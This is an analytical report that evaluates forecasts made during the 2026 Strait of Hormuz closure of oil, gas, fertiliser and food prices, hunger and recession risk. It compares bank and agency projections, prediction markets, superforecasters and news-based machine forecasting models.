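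By the autumn, banks disagreed about where oil prices were heading. In September, Bank of America raised its forecast for the second half from $83 to $95 a barrel and warned that Brent could pass $150 if the conflict lasted into the spring, according to International Business Times' *Brent Oil Could Skyrocket Past $150 If Wars Continue* (2026). A month later, J.P. Morgan said that weaker demand could hold oil at $90, rather than the $120 to $140 some forecasters feared, even if supplies stayed limited for another year. On 4 November, Rabobank projected that Brent would average $120 in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rabobank Sees Brent Averaging $120 in First Half of 2027* (2026). The spot price fell below $100 the same day, and that week the EIA forecast a price below $90 by the second quarter.

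The Rabobank and EIA forecasts differ by about $30, mostly because they disagree about whether exporters can keep finding ways around the strait and refill the world's stocks. The EIA assumes they can, with new pipeline capacity in the United Arab Emirates and stocks growing by 3.5 million barrels a day in the first half of 2027. The bank ING took the same view on 2 December and expected no large price rise, because oil was still leaving the Gulf. On the same day, Iran's armed forces chief threatened to strike oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked Iran's energy sites.

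## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz: gas, fertiliser and food

The closure trapped the Gulf's gas and fertiliser as well as its oil. In March Máximo Torero, the FAO's chief economist, told a UN briefing that the strait normally carries a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and up to 30 per cent of internationally traded fertiliser (ReliefWeb, *FAO Chief Economist warns of severe global food security risks*, 2026). The Gulf also supplies nearly half of the world's traded sulphur, which fertiliser makers need to process phosphate rock. By December, there was enough price data to test the forecasts for gas, fertiliser and food commodities fairly, but the forecasts for 2027 harvests and for hunger could not yet be tested.

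### From gas to harvest

According to GhanaWeb (2026), gas accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the cost of making ammonia, which factories use to make urea, the main nitrogen fertiliser. The closure reduced fertiliser supply because Gulf factories could not ship their output and Indian factories that run on Qatari gas had to cut production. CFR (2026), the American think tank, explains that farmers could then use less fertiliser and accept lower yields, switch to crops that need less of it, or pay the higher price and risk bankruptcy.

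Torero warned that even modest cuts in fertiliser can cause disproportionately large falls in yield, especially where farmers use little. The losses are disproportionate per kilogram of fertiliser, but not necessarily in percentage terms. Suppose a hectare treated with *N* kilograms of nitrogen yields 3 + 0.04*N* − 0.0001*N*² tonnes of grain. A farmer who cuts nitrogen from 180 to 144 kilograms loses about 8 kilograms of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen, while one who cuts it from 30 to 24 loses about 35. Both cuts are 20 per cent, and they reduce yields by about 4 and 5 per cent respectively.

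The amount of fertiliser at stake was also smaller than the strait's share of trade suggests. About 16 million tonnes pass through the strait each year, according to Milling MEA's *Fertilizer prices set to rise over 30% in 2026, World Bank warns* (2026). If half of that weight is plant nutrient, a full year's closure would remove about 8 million tonnes of nutrient, or 4 per cent of world use. World use fell by about the same amount in 2022, and the next year's cereal harvest was a record. The true loss would be somewhat higher, because this estimate excludes production lost in Asian factories that ran short of gas.

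Forecasters can observe some of these steps much sooner than others. Tanker traffic fell by more than 90 per cent within days, and gas and urea prices rose in the same week. Few countries measure how much fertiliser farmers apply, so analysts infer it months later from sales and imports. Yields are known only at harvest, which is in summer 2027 for winter wheat sown in autumn 2026. Hunger counts depend on household surveys, and the main annual report on acute hunger comes out the following spring.

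### Gas prices and the damage at Ras Laffan

The World Bank publishes commodity forecasts every April and October. The table compares its forecasts from before and during the war with its latest estimates of the change in each commodity's average price from 2025 to 2026. The last column comes from the Bank's October releases and includes a forecast for the final weeks of the year.

| | Forecast, October 2025 | Forecast, April 2026 | Estimate, October 2026 |
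|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, Europe | −10% | +25% | about +60% |
| Fertiliser index | −3% | +31% | +14% |
| Food index | −1% | +2% | +10% |

In April the World Bank expected European gas to average $15 per million British thermal units in 2026, up from $12 in 2025. The latest estimate implies about $19. By September, European and Asian LNG prices had more than doubled from pre-war levels because Gulf exports stayed low, Asian power stations needed more gas and European stocks were small, according to the Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026). A mid-March forecast that prices would stay the same would have been more accurate. The Dutch benchmark price was then just over €60 a megawatt-hour, or roughly $20 per million British thermal units. Holding it there until December gives an average of about $19 for the year, though starting from another week would have given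 a different result.

On 18 March Iran hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's LNG complex, and put about 17 per cent of the country's LNG capacity out of use. That is about 3.4 per cent of world supply, whereas closing the strait cut off about 20 per cent. The attack also came nearly six weeks before the Bank's April forecast, so the Bank could already account for it. The longer closure therefore explains more of the forecast error than the attack does.

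The damage matters more for how long gas stays expensive. Estimates of the repair time range from three to five years. The Bank assumes the damaged units will stay offline, which would keep Gulf exports below their pre-war level after the strait reopens. In April it expected European gas to return to $12 in 2027. Its October forecasts imply nearly $18 in 2027 and about $12.50 in 2028.

The forecasts for Asia are harder to score. In April the Bank forecast that the average price of Japan's LNG imports would rise by 33 per cent, to $16. Japan buys much of its LNG under long-term contracts that follow the oil price with a delay, so its average import price rises less than the price of a single cargo. The doubling of Asian LNG prices suggests the forecast was too low but does not show by how much. American gas was generally cheaper than in February, probably because export terminals were already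 liquefying as much as they could.

### Fertiliser prices

Urea prices rose by nearly 46 per cent between February and March, according to the World Bank's *Food and Nutrition Security Update 121* (2026). In March the FAO projected that fertiliser prices would average 15 to 20 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 if the crisis persisted. This projection was probably too low. The World Bank's fertiliser index rose by more than 12 per cent in the first quarter and surged in the second, then fell by 22 per cent in the third. If the third-quarter fall returned the index to about its first-quarter level, its first-half average was more than 25 per cent above its late-2025 average.

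The World Bank's April forecast for the whole year was too high. The Bank expected the index to rise by 31 per cent and urea by 60 per cent, to $675 a tonne. The index is now on course to rise by 14 per cent, exactly halfway between the pre-war and April forecasts. The Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026) also warned of even higher prices if the disruption lasted beyond the third quarter. It did, but by October the index had lost all of its spring surge.

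The Bank assumed too short a closure, which on its own would have made its fertiliser forecast too low, as its gas forecast was. The fertiliser forecast was not too low, so the Bank must also have overestimated how much a given disruption would raise fertiliser prices, or for how long.

The usual relationship between gas and fertiliser prices also did not hold. In IFPRI's regression, a 60 per cent rise in European gas prices implies a rise of about 52 per cent in fertiliser prices. In the third quarter, gas prices surged while fertiliser prices fell. One likely reason is that European gas prices determine costs for European factories, while American producers were paying no more for gas than before the war.

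Demand was weak too. Urea prices in Baltic ports fell 12 per cent between October and late November, and Kommersant's *Цены на карбамид в портах Балтики с октября снизились на 12%* (2026) reports large stocks in several countries and little interest from buyers in Europe, the United States and South-East Asia. The lower price could mean that supply has recovered, which would reduce the danger to the 2027 harvest, or that farmers have decided to use less urea, in which case yields may still fall. Other fertilisers rose less in price than urea in the spring but have remained expensive.

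### Food prices

The forecasts for food, by contrast, were too low. The World Bank expected its food index to rise by 2.4 per cent in 2026. In October it raised this to about 10 per cent and forecast another 7 per cent for 2027. The Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to disrupted grain shipments, El Niño, and expensive fuel and fertiliser. Only the fuel and fertiliser costs come mainly from the Gulf, so the low forecast does not mean that the Bank underestimated the effect of the closure. In April the Bank had listed El Niño as a risk but had not given it a probability.

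The FAO's food price index was about 5 per cent higher in November than in February, the last month before the war would have affected it much, so a no-change forecast made when the war began would have been slightly too low. The index fell from 133.7 points in October (first published as 133.9) to 132.0 in November, 17.6 per cent below its March 2022 peak.

Cereal prices rose less than earlier estimates of pass-through from fertiliser prices implied. The fertiliser index rose by nearly 30 per cent in the second quarter. On estimates by Bogmans and his IMF colleagues, that should have raised cereal prices by about 20 per cent one quarter later. In November the FAO's cereal index was 7.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Anadolu's *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi* (2026), and some of that increase came from disruption in the Black Sea. Large stocks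 probably limited the rise. In spring the FAO expected stocks at the end of the 2025/26 season to equal 32.2 per cent of a year's use.

The war affected food prices faster through biofuel than through fertiliser. Food prices rose by 5 per cent in the two months after the war began, mainly because of oils and meals, according to the World Bank's *Food prices feel the heat* (2026). A broad food price index can also change for reasons unrelated to war. Sugar, for example, cost 28.8 per cent more in October than a year earlier, partly because rain had disrupted the Brazilian harvest. Its price then fell by 9.7 per cent in November, largely because the Brazilian currency weakened.

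In April, FAO's *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* (2026) described the risks as notably greater than in 2022 and warned of a "perfect storm" if a strong El Niño also developed. A very strong El Niño has since developed, but prices have stayed well below their 2022 peak. The warning also covered food inflation over the next few years, so it could still prove right. In the World Bank's adverse scenario for 2027, food prices are 12 per cent higher than in its main forecast and exceed their 2022 level.

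### Food imports into the Gulf states

The Gulf states depend on ships for their own food. According to figures that spread early in the war, the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council receive more than 80 per cent of their calories through the strait, the closure had disrupted 70 per cent of the region's food imports by mid-March, and consumer prices rose by 40 to 120 per cent. These percentages usually circulate without customs records or official price indices to support them, so they should not count as measurements. Retailers, including the Lulu chain, reportedly flew in staples.

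The 80 per cent figure is probably the share of their food that the Gulf states import, which is roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Not all of those imports pass through the strait. Saudi Arabia, which has more than half of the six states' population, has large ports on the Red Sea. Oman's main ports and Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates also lie outside the strait. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no ports outside it, so they were much more exposed. CFR's description of the Gulf's food importers as "cut off" is closest to the truth for these three.

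The price figures also need checking against national inflation data. If food makes up a fifth of household spending, a rise of 40 to 120 per cent in all food prices would add 8 to 24 percentage points to inflation. Price rises that large are more plausible for fresh produce that had to come by air than for food as a whole. "Disrupted" is also vague, because it could mean that a cargo arrived late by lorry or that it never arrived.

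### Harvests still to come

In April the FAO forecast lower yields later in 2026 and in 2027. It now puts the 2026 cereal harvest at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 per cent below the 2025 record but still the second largest ever. The earliest evidence of a fertiliser effect comes from rice, because Asian farmers planted much of the 2026 crop after the closure began. The FAO expects rice production to fall by 2.5 per cent, but it attributes this largely to farmers' poor profit margins and El Niño. Expensive fertiliser reduces margins, so it may have contributed, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of the weather.

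World cereal stocks are likely to grow by 1.8 per cent by the end of the 2026/27 season, but much of the increase is wheat that Russia and Ukraine cannot easily export. For 2027, the FAO reports that expensive fertiliser and fuel are discouraging several major producers from planting more wheat, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10 per cent. Prospects in Argentina are strong.

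### The hunger forecast

WFP (2026) forecast in March that almost 45 million more people could fall into acute hunger if the conflict did not end by the middle of the year and oil stayed above $100 a barrel. They would join 318 million who were already acutely hungry. WFP used much the same method as in 2022, but raised transport and food costs to match oil at $100. The regional percentages imply that about 240 million people were already hungry in the 53 countries the forecast covers, so the increase is about 19 per cent.

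Whether the conditions were met depends on how strictly they are read. Spot Brent averaged just over $100 in the second quarter, but the June deal had brought it down to little more than $70 by mid-year. On 5 June, before the deal, the agency said its scenario was unfolding, describing the condition as oil "around" $100 through June (Le Poidevin (2026)).

As evidence, the WFP cited 2.5 million more people in Somalia, 2.3 million in Afghanistan and 1.3 million in Sri Lanka who were struggling to meet basic food needs or at risk of doing so. These were also model estimates. The Afghan figure was based on a scenario with a prolonged closure of the border with Pakistan and further escalation in the Middle East.

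The most recent global count cannot test the March forecast, which implied that 363 million people would face acute hunger. Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026) reported in November that at least 266 million do, but that is the count for 2025, before the war, according to allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026). The 2025 count covers 47 countries, while the 2024 count of 296 million covered 53, according to peer.eu (2026). The share of people going hungry in the countries analysed rose slightly, from 22.3 to 22.9 per cent, and UNICEF (2026) attributes the apparent fall in numbers largely to missing data.

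Regional hunger estimates differ by as much as the increase WFP predicted. For East and Southern Africa, its forecast of 17.7 million more hungry people implies a starting figure of 100 million. In March, the World Bank reported more than 87 million people facing hunger there. In May, its *Food and Nutrition Security Update 122* (2026) reported up to 67 million in need of food assistance. The drop of 20 million probably reflects different definitions or coverage more than any real improvement.

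The count for 2026 should appear in spring 2027, and it will include the effects of civil war in Sudan, drought, El Niño and cuts in aid. In late November the FAO and WFP warned that hunger would worsen in 16 hotspots over the next six months (Schoenthaler (2026), in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*). They attributed hunger in the worst-affected places to conflict, displacement, economic hardship and extreme weather. WFP could test part of its March forecast sooner by rerunning the calculation with the oil and food prices that poor countries actually paid.

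## Economists' surveys, superforecasters and prediction markets

Most forecasts of the 2026 closure were wrong about how long it would last, which the modellers had to assume. Other methods rely on people's direct judgments of such questions. Survey firms collect economists' forecasts, tournaments score volunteers on their probabilities, and traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts like the one on Saddam Hussein in 2003, which now usually pay $1 if the event happens.

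### How economists revised their forecasts in 2022

The firm Consensus Economics publishes long-range forecasts four times a year, and its January and April 2022 surveys fell just before and just after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Macroeconomic Expectations in a War*, Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan (2025) treated the difference between the two forecasts as the expected cost of the war. They added up the lost output from 2022 to 2027 for each of 29 countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

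The total expected loss was $2.44 trillion, or 45 per cent of the region's GDP in 2021. Ukraine's expected loss was 193 per cent of a year's GDP and Russia's was 92 per cent. The expected spillover to the other 27 countries was about $370 billion, or 11 per cent of a year's GDP, spread over six years. Expected losses were about 2 percentage points larger for every 150 kilometres closer a country was to the fighting.

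This method attributes every change in the forecasts to the war, including any that came from China's lockdowns or rising interest rates. Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan checked it against Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The forecasts of July 2014 implied a total loss of $753 billion, and the actual shortfall from the pre-war forecasts was $758 billion. But the method is weakest on spillovers to other countries. Russia and Ukraine lost about $450 billion more than the July forecasts implied, while the other countries did about $440 billion better. Nearly all the loss forecast outside Russia and Ukraine was in Türkiye, which had suffered a currency crisis before Russia moved into Crimea.

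Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan also studied what makes forecasters change their minds. For each month, they compared how far each forecaster was from the average with how far the same forecaster had been a month earlier. A coefficient near 1 means that forecasters are keeping to their old positions, and one near 0 means that they have started afresh. For Ukraine, the coefficient fell almost to zero in the first survey after the invasion. It was also low around some later events, such as Ukraine's recapture of Kherson, but otherwise rose again as forecasters came to expect a war of attrition. Forecasters responded to news about the future as well as to data. In mid-2022, for example, talk of reconstruction plans encouraged forecasts of rapid Ukrainian growth in 2023.

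The standard deviation of one-year-ahead forecasts for Ukraine's growth rose from 0.35 to 15.1 percentage points, but forecasts for later years diverged much less. Gorodnichenko and Vasudevan infer that economists expected a short war, although none had stated how long they thought it would last.

### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s and reported on about 28,000 of them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than chance, and their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead. Slow-moving subjects are a partial exception. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at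 predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes.

Tetlock then led a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The team chose the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers as superforecasters. Calibration Ledger's *Good Judgment Project Superforecasters* gives their average Brier score as about 0.25, against 0.37 for a control group. The tournament added the errors on yes and no, so its scale ran from 0 to 2, and the scores are about 0.125 and 0.185 on the 0-to-1 scale. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were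 100 days ahead.

Little of this evidence concerns economic knock-on effects. Good Judgment, the company that Tetlock co-founded, reports in *Full Marks from The Economist* that its superforecasters were right on all eight of their forecasts for 2023 that could be checked, including world growth of 3 per cent and Chinese growth of 5 per cent. But forecasting growth in an ordinary year is different from forecasting how much the closure of a strait would reduce it. A tournament could test that skill by asking for one inflation forecast if the strait closes and another if it stays open, then scoring whichever applied.

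### Whether a war starts, and when

Online crowds foresaw the 2022 invasion of Ukraine fairly well. Shortly before it, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities, was 79 per cent, and the site's own weighted average was 65 per cent. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, also expected the invasion and bet on it, according to its *Team achievements*, though teams tend to publicise their successes.

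Forecasts of the war's course were much worse. Soon after the invasion, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that a crowd gave a 71 per cent chance that at least three of six big Ukrainian cities would fall by 1 June. Only two did, Kherson and Mariupol. Military experts made the same mistake. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that they foresaw the attack but were very certain in their misjudgement of both armies' strength.

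*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), the largest study of prediction markets, covers every trade on Polymarket, the biggest such market, up to September 2026. It identifies 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first news report, the price was at least 50 cents for only 56 per cent of the events that had a contract trading. The median price was 76 cents for sanctions and other diplomatic measures but 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. The market was right about all 51 scheduled central bank decisions in the study.

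Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, and Fan and colleagues used these to separate whether an event happens from when:

chance of the event by a date = chance that it happens at all × chance that it comes by that date if it happens

On 21 February 2026, a week before the first strikes on Iran, a contract for an American strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and one for a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. Together, the prices implied a 27 per cent chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) that a strike would come within the week if one came by the end of the year. That estimate was too low, and the February contract fell further, to 7 cents, on the day before the attack. In mid-January traders had instead overestimated the chance of a strike by the end of that month, putting it at 78 per cent.

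Across all the questions with several deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. An event followed within seven days on 3.9 per cent of the days studied, so a forecaster who always said 3.9 per cent would have had a Brier score of 0.038. Using the prices for all the deadlines together gave a slightly better score of 0.033. Treating the price of the nearest suitable contract as the chance for the coming week would have given 0.062, which is worse than the constant forecast.

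Some traders may have had inside information about the start of the Iran war. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting, in the hours before the strike, that one would happen by 28 February. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found a spike in betting an hour beforehand. Even if these traders did have inside information, a price that moves an hour before a war gives an oil importer too little time to respond. Fan and colleagues found that no group of accounts, including new ones, forecast events in the next one or three days better than the current price did.

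### Odds on the strait and on oil

After the twelve-day war of 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2 per cent chance that the Strait of Hormuz would close by the end of that year (ADQ's *Will the Strait of Hormuz be closed before 2026?* (2025)). That forecast was much more accurate than the 52 per cent prediction markets had given during the war, but it covered only a few calm months.

*How Polymarket Priced the 2026 Iran/Hormuz Crisis* (Armani, 2026) tracks the market's odds during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Traders put the chance of closure at 23 per cent on 27 February, 72 per cent the next day, when the bombing began, and more than 95 per cent by 7 March. They then bet on whether traffic would be normal again by the end of May. They put the chance of that at 77 per cent on 17 April, when Iran declared the strait open, but at only 8 per cent by 14 May. The strait was still shut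 in June.

| Question | Date of forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine (Metaculus) | Shortly before | 79% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Three of six Ukrainian cities fall by 1 June 2022 | Soon after the invasion | 71% | No | 0.50 |
| US strikes Iran by 28 February 2026 (Polymarket) | 21 February | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| US strikes Iran by 31 December 2026 (Polymarket) | 21 February | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
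| Hormuz traffic normal by 31 May (Polymarket) | 17 April | 77% | No | 0.59 |
| Hormuz traffic normal by 31 May (Polymarket) | 14 May | 8% | No | 0.01 |
| Hormuz traffic normal on any day before September (Metaculus) | Mid-June | 68% | Yes | 0.10 |

These forecasts are too few to rank the sites, especially since a different choice of date would change several scores. In April, traders with money at stake were briefly almost as optimistic as the EIA, which assumed that the conflict would end that month.

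The last row shows a different problem. Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* could resolve yes after only one day of normal traffic. The crowd was right, but the blockade returned in July, so an importer who had planned on lasting relief would have been wrong.

Few questions are about volumes. Good Judgment Open, a public site run by Tetlock's company, asked in January 2026 whether daily tanker transits through the strait would fall below 15 for two days running. At one point, the crowd's forecast was 56 per cent, up from about 21 per cent a month earlier (Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will tanker ship daily transit calls* (2026)). This was probably just before the war, since traffic collapsed within days of the first strikes. Transit counts do not measure how much oil is lost, which also depends on pipelines and stocks.

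Many oil contracts pay out if the price touches a level at any time, so their odds are easy to mistake for forecasts of the final price. Traders on Kalshi, an American prediction market, put the chance that American crude would reach $130 in 2026 at 61 per cent on 2 May, according to Octagon AI (2026). If a price moves at random, the chance of touching a higher level is about twice the chance of ending above it, because once the price gets there it is equally likely to finish on either side. The 61 per cent chance of touching $130 thus implied about a 30 per cent chance of ending the year above it. In November the odds of reaching even $115 by the end of the year were 9.5 per cent (DeFi Rate's *WTI Oil Price Predictions*). If American crude stays below $130 for the rest of the year, the May forecast will have a Brier score of 0.37.

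Kalshi's oil contracts track the market closely over a single day. Armani (2026), in *Self-calibrating commodity event contracts*, found that their average error against the next day's closing price was $2.88 across 43 trading days. The previous close might have predicted the price equally well, because oil often moved by that much in a day in 2026.

### Recession odds in 2026

Economists raised their estimates of the risk of an American recession soon after the strait closed. In March Moody's Analytics put the chance within twelve months at 48.6 per cent, the consultancy EY-Parthenon at 40 and Goldman Sachs at 30, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in normal times (Fortune (2026)). Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities* (2026) reported similar figures of 34 and 35 per cent from prediction markets.

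Economists in The Wall Street Journal's April survey put the probability of a recession at 33 per cent on average, with individual answers from 1 to 85 (EconomicGreenfield's *The April 2026 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2026)). The average fell to 25 per cent in July. Most of the July answers came in before the fighting resumed (Econbrowser's *GDP’s Trajectory* (2026)), so the fall reflects the June peace deal. The same economists expected oil to be near $70 at the end of December (Financial News' *U.S. Economists Say Recession Odds Fall Even Amid Iran War* (2026)), but Brent was still at $95 on 2 December.

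They were right to lower the odds, although the peace they expected did not last. By 8 November, Kalshi's odds of a recession in 2026 were close to zero (24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026)). If none occurs, Kalshi's March forecast of 35 per cent will have a Brier score of 0.12. In a December survey of macroeconomists, the most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and respondents thought the likeliest cause was a collapse in AI spending rather than oil (Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026)).

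Economists expected the war to affect prices more than output. In May, 94 per cent of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected global inflation to rise, but only 13 per cent thought a global recession possible (*Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost*, 2026).

The most useful surveys asked conditional questions. In March, the Wall Street Journal asked economists how high oil would have to go to make a recession more likely than not. Their answers ranged from $90 to $200 and averaged $138, and on average they thought high prices would have to last 14 weeks. American crude never stayed near $138, so the lack of a recession does not test the average answer. The $90 answer looks wrong, since American crude averaged $91 in March alone. Also in March, the Kent Clark Center (2026), at the University of Chicago, asked 47 economists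 how much their forecasts of inflation and growth would change if oil were $100 for the rest of the year instead of $75. This question isolates the fourth link because it specifies the oil price.

### Which of the four links these methods cover

| Method | Duration | Supply lost | Price | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' surveys | Usually an unstated assumption | Rarely | Oil price on a set date | Growth, inflation, recession odds |
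| Superforecasters and online crowds | Events by a deadline | A few tanker counts | Occasionally | Broad growth figures |
| Prediction markets | Events by several deadlines | Rarely | Odds of reaching a level | Recession odds, monthly inflation |

These methods do not usually trace how crude prices affect the prices of diesel, fertiliser or bread. They are mainly useful for supplying the probabilities that models lack. Weighting the Dallas Fed's third-quarter prices of $68 (strait open) and $115 (strait closed) by Polymarket's 17 April estimate of a 77 per cent chance of normal traffic gives an average of $79. Using its 14 May estimate of 8 per cent gives $111. Brent averaged between $91 and $99. The dates do not match exactly, since the market's deadline was a month earlier than the model's, but the $32 gap shows how much a price forecast can change when only the probability of normal traffic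 changes.

### Paid to warn or paid to be right

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a closure is 30 per cent, reporting 30 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 60 gives 0.30, which is worse. Contests that give a prize only to the winner weaken the incentive to be honest, because a bold forecast has a better chance of finishing first.

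Analysts who advise governments or companies face different consequences for their errors. If missing a crisis harms a client nine times as much as a false alarm, the client should prepare whenever the chance of a crisis is above 10 per cent. Nine in ten warnings issued at that threshold will be false. Frequent false alarms are therefore not evidence of dishonesty, but good warnings are hard to tell from bad ones when an analyst gives no probability. Principus's (2022) notes on Tetlock and Gardner's book list purposes that forecasts serve besides accuracy, including entertainment, political agendas, impressing people and comforting them.

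Some incentives discourage alarming forecasts. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told Fortune in March that economists were reluctant to use the word "recession" after earlier wrong calls. Some forecasters may have been similarly reluctant in 1990.

Brooks makes the most serious accusation about incentives. He extends his charge of industry lobbying from the $380 forecasts to the 2026 forecasts of $150 or $200, and to early criticism of the American blockade of Iran. Knowing who pays for a forecast does help readers judge it.

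However, the 2026 record does not fit the accusation well. Krugman, an academic economist, also took the prospect of $200 oil seriously. J.P. Morgan, which published the $380 scenario, thought in October 2026 that oil might stay well below the prices other forecasters feared. The forecast from Enverus, which sells research to energy companies, came within a dollar of the autumn peak in futures. Brooks also has a position to defend, since he supports the blockade and has made his own forecast of the peak, though he admits his analysis might be wrong.

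## Machine forecasting: price models, hunger warnings and language models

Computer programs avoid some of the incentives that distort human forecasts, such as protecting a reputation or reassuring clients, but they learn from numbers and text that people produced, including the forecasts of banks and lobbyists. The programs that matter for forecasting the effects of regional wars are price models that learn from past prices and news, systems that warn of food crises, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can attempt almost any question.

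### Price models that read the news

The VARs that economists used before 2022 take in only numbers, so a war affects their forecasts only after it has changed prices, production or stocks, whereas news arrives sooner. To test whether headlines alone are useful, Hashami and Maldonado (2025), in *Can News Predict the Direction of Oil Price Volatility?*, collected 592,858 headlines from 2014 to 2023. They measured each day's volatility by adding up the squared changes in the price of Brent over five-minute intervals. Their models predicted whether volatility would be higher or lower than the day before. Volatility rises in both crashes and spikes, so these predictions don't show whether the oil price will go up or down.

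The benchmark, which predicts volatility from volatility over the past day, week and month, was right 65 per cent of the time. Forecasts based on the number of headlines that day were right 71 per cent of the time, as were those using FastText, an older method that turns words into lists of numbers. The same approach with the newer language models Gemini and Llama reached 69 per cent, which was not a significant improvement on the benchmark. Programs that rated headlines as positive or negative did worse than the benchmark, at 54 to 61 per cent.

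Hashami and Maldonado tried twelve text methods, and only two beat the benchmark at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.013. Neither passes a strict correction for testing twelve methods, which requires a p-value below 0.004. In one passage of the paper, the model uses one day's news to predict the next day's volatility, but in another it uses news from the same day. If the second passage is right, the headline count may work because journalists were already writing about that day's price swings.

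Hashami and Maldonado tested on the last fifth of their data, which would run from about the start of 2022. Nearly all the test days would fall during the war in Ukraine, so the gain is not limited to calm markets. But they do not report accuracy separately for the weeks after the invasion, when a forecast would have been most valuable, and the test has no calm period for comparison.

Ghali, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Commodity Price Shocks Using Temporal and Semantic Fusion of Prices Signals*, tried to predict years in which the average commodity price would rise by more than 25 per cent. One AI agent summarised the commodity news of each year from 1960 to 2023, and another checked the facts. A neural network then used recent prices and summaries to estimate the chance of a spike in the following year. Its AUC was 0.94, meaning it had a 94 per cent chance of ranking a randomly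 chosen spike year above a randomly chosen ordinary year. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without the news summaries the network scored 0.46, and three standard methods scored between 0.34 and 0.57.

The sample has only 64 years and few spikes. The paper also gives an accuracy of 0.91, a precision of 0.83 (the share of the model's predictions that were right) and a recall of 0.91 (the share of actual cases it found), with precision and recall averaged over spike and ordinary years. A model that never predicted a spike would get the same figures in a test of eleven years with one spike. Ghali and colleagues report elsewhere that their model missed no spikes in the held-out years, so the two results probably come from different tests. Neither result is strong evidence with so few years.

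Hindsight could also explain part of the result. The AI agent wrote its summaries decades after most of the events, when it was clear which ones had mattered. A summary of 1972 might stress the Soviet grain purchases, whose size nobody knew at first. Fact-checking the summaries does not remove this advantage. Yearly data are also too coarse for wars, since a forecast for 2022 would have used news only up to December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

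Software can help a forecaster notice that a market has changed. *Closely spaced change-point detection with an application to geopolitical shocks* (Waychal, Laha and Sinha, 2026) presents a test for abrupt shifts in a price series that works even when few days of data follow the shift. In simulations, it detected 78 per cent of shifts and gave false alarms in 9 per cent of series without one. A standard test detected 77 per cent and gave false alarms in 13 per cent. The paper applies the test to oil and gas prices during the Iran war. The test can show that an old model no longer fits, but only after prices have moved.

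### Warnings of hunger

Food crises leave more time for a warning than oil shocks, because months pass between a failed harvest or a lost income and hunger. In 2023 Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger published *Predicting food crises using news streams* in *Science Advances*. They used 11.2 million news articles about food-insecure countries, published between 1980 and 2020. With a program that analyses the meaning of sentences, they searched for phrases that writers had presented as causes of food insecurity, then added phrases with similar meanings. The resulting 167 text features covered subjects such as drought, pests, political instability and displacement.

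They calculated how often the news mentioned each feature together with each district. Their model combined these figures with past hunger levels and standard risk measures, such as food prices, rainfall and conflict deaths, to predict each district's position on the five-step scale that aid agencies use for acute hunger. They tested it in 21 countries between July 2009 and July 2020. Adding the news data improved forecasts up to twelve months ahead.

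Hunger is persistent, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Suppose 200 of 1,000 districts are in crisis, and over the next six months 30 of them recover and 30 other districts enter a crisis. A no-change forecast is right about 94 per cent of districts, but it misses every new crisis. A warning system should therefore be judged mainly on how well it predicts which districts will change.

The method suits local causes better than spillovers. Journalists in a district may write about a drought or a militia months before the harvest fails, but a closed strait affects the district through fertiliser, freight and the exchange rate, and local news may not mention it until shop prices rise. The test period ended before the invasion of Ukraine, and nobody has yet shown that news features would have predicted which districts suffered from the price rises of 2022 or 2026.

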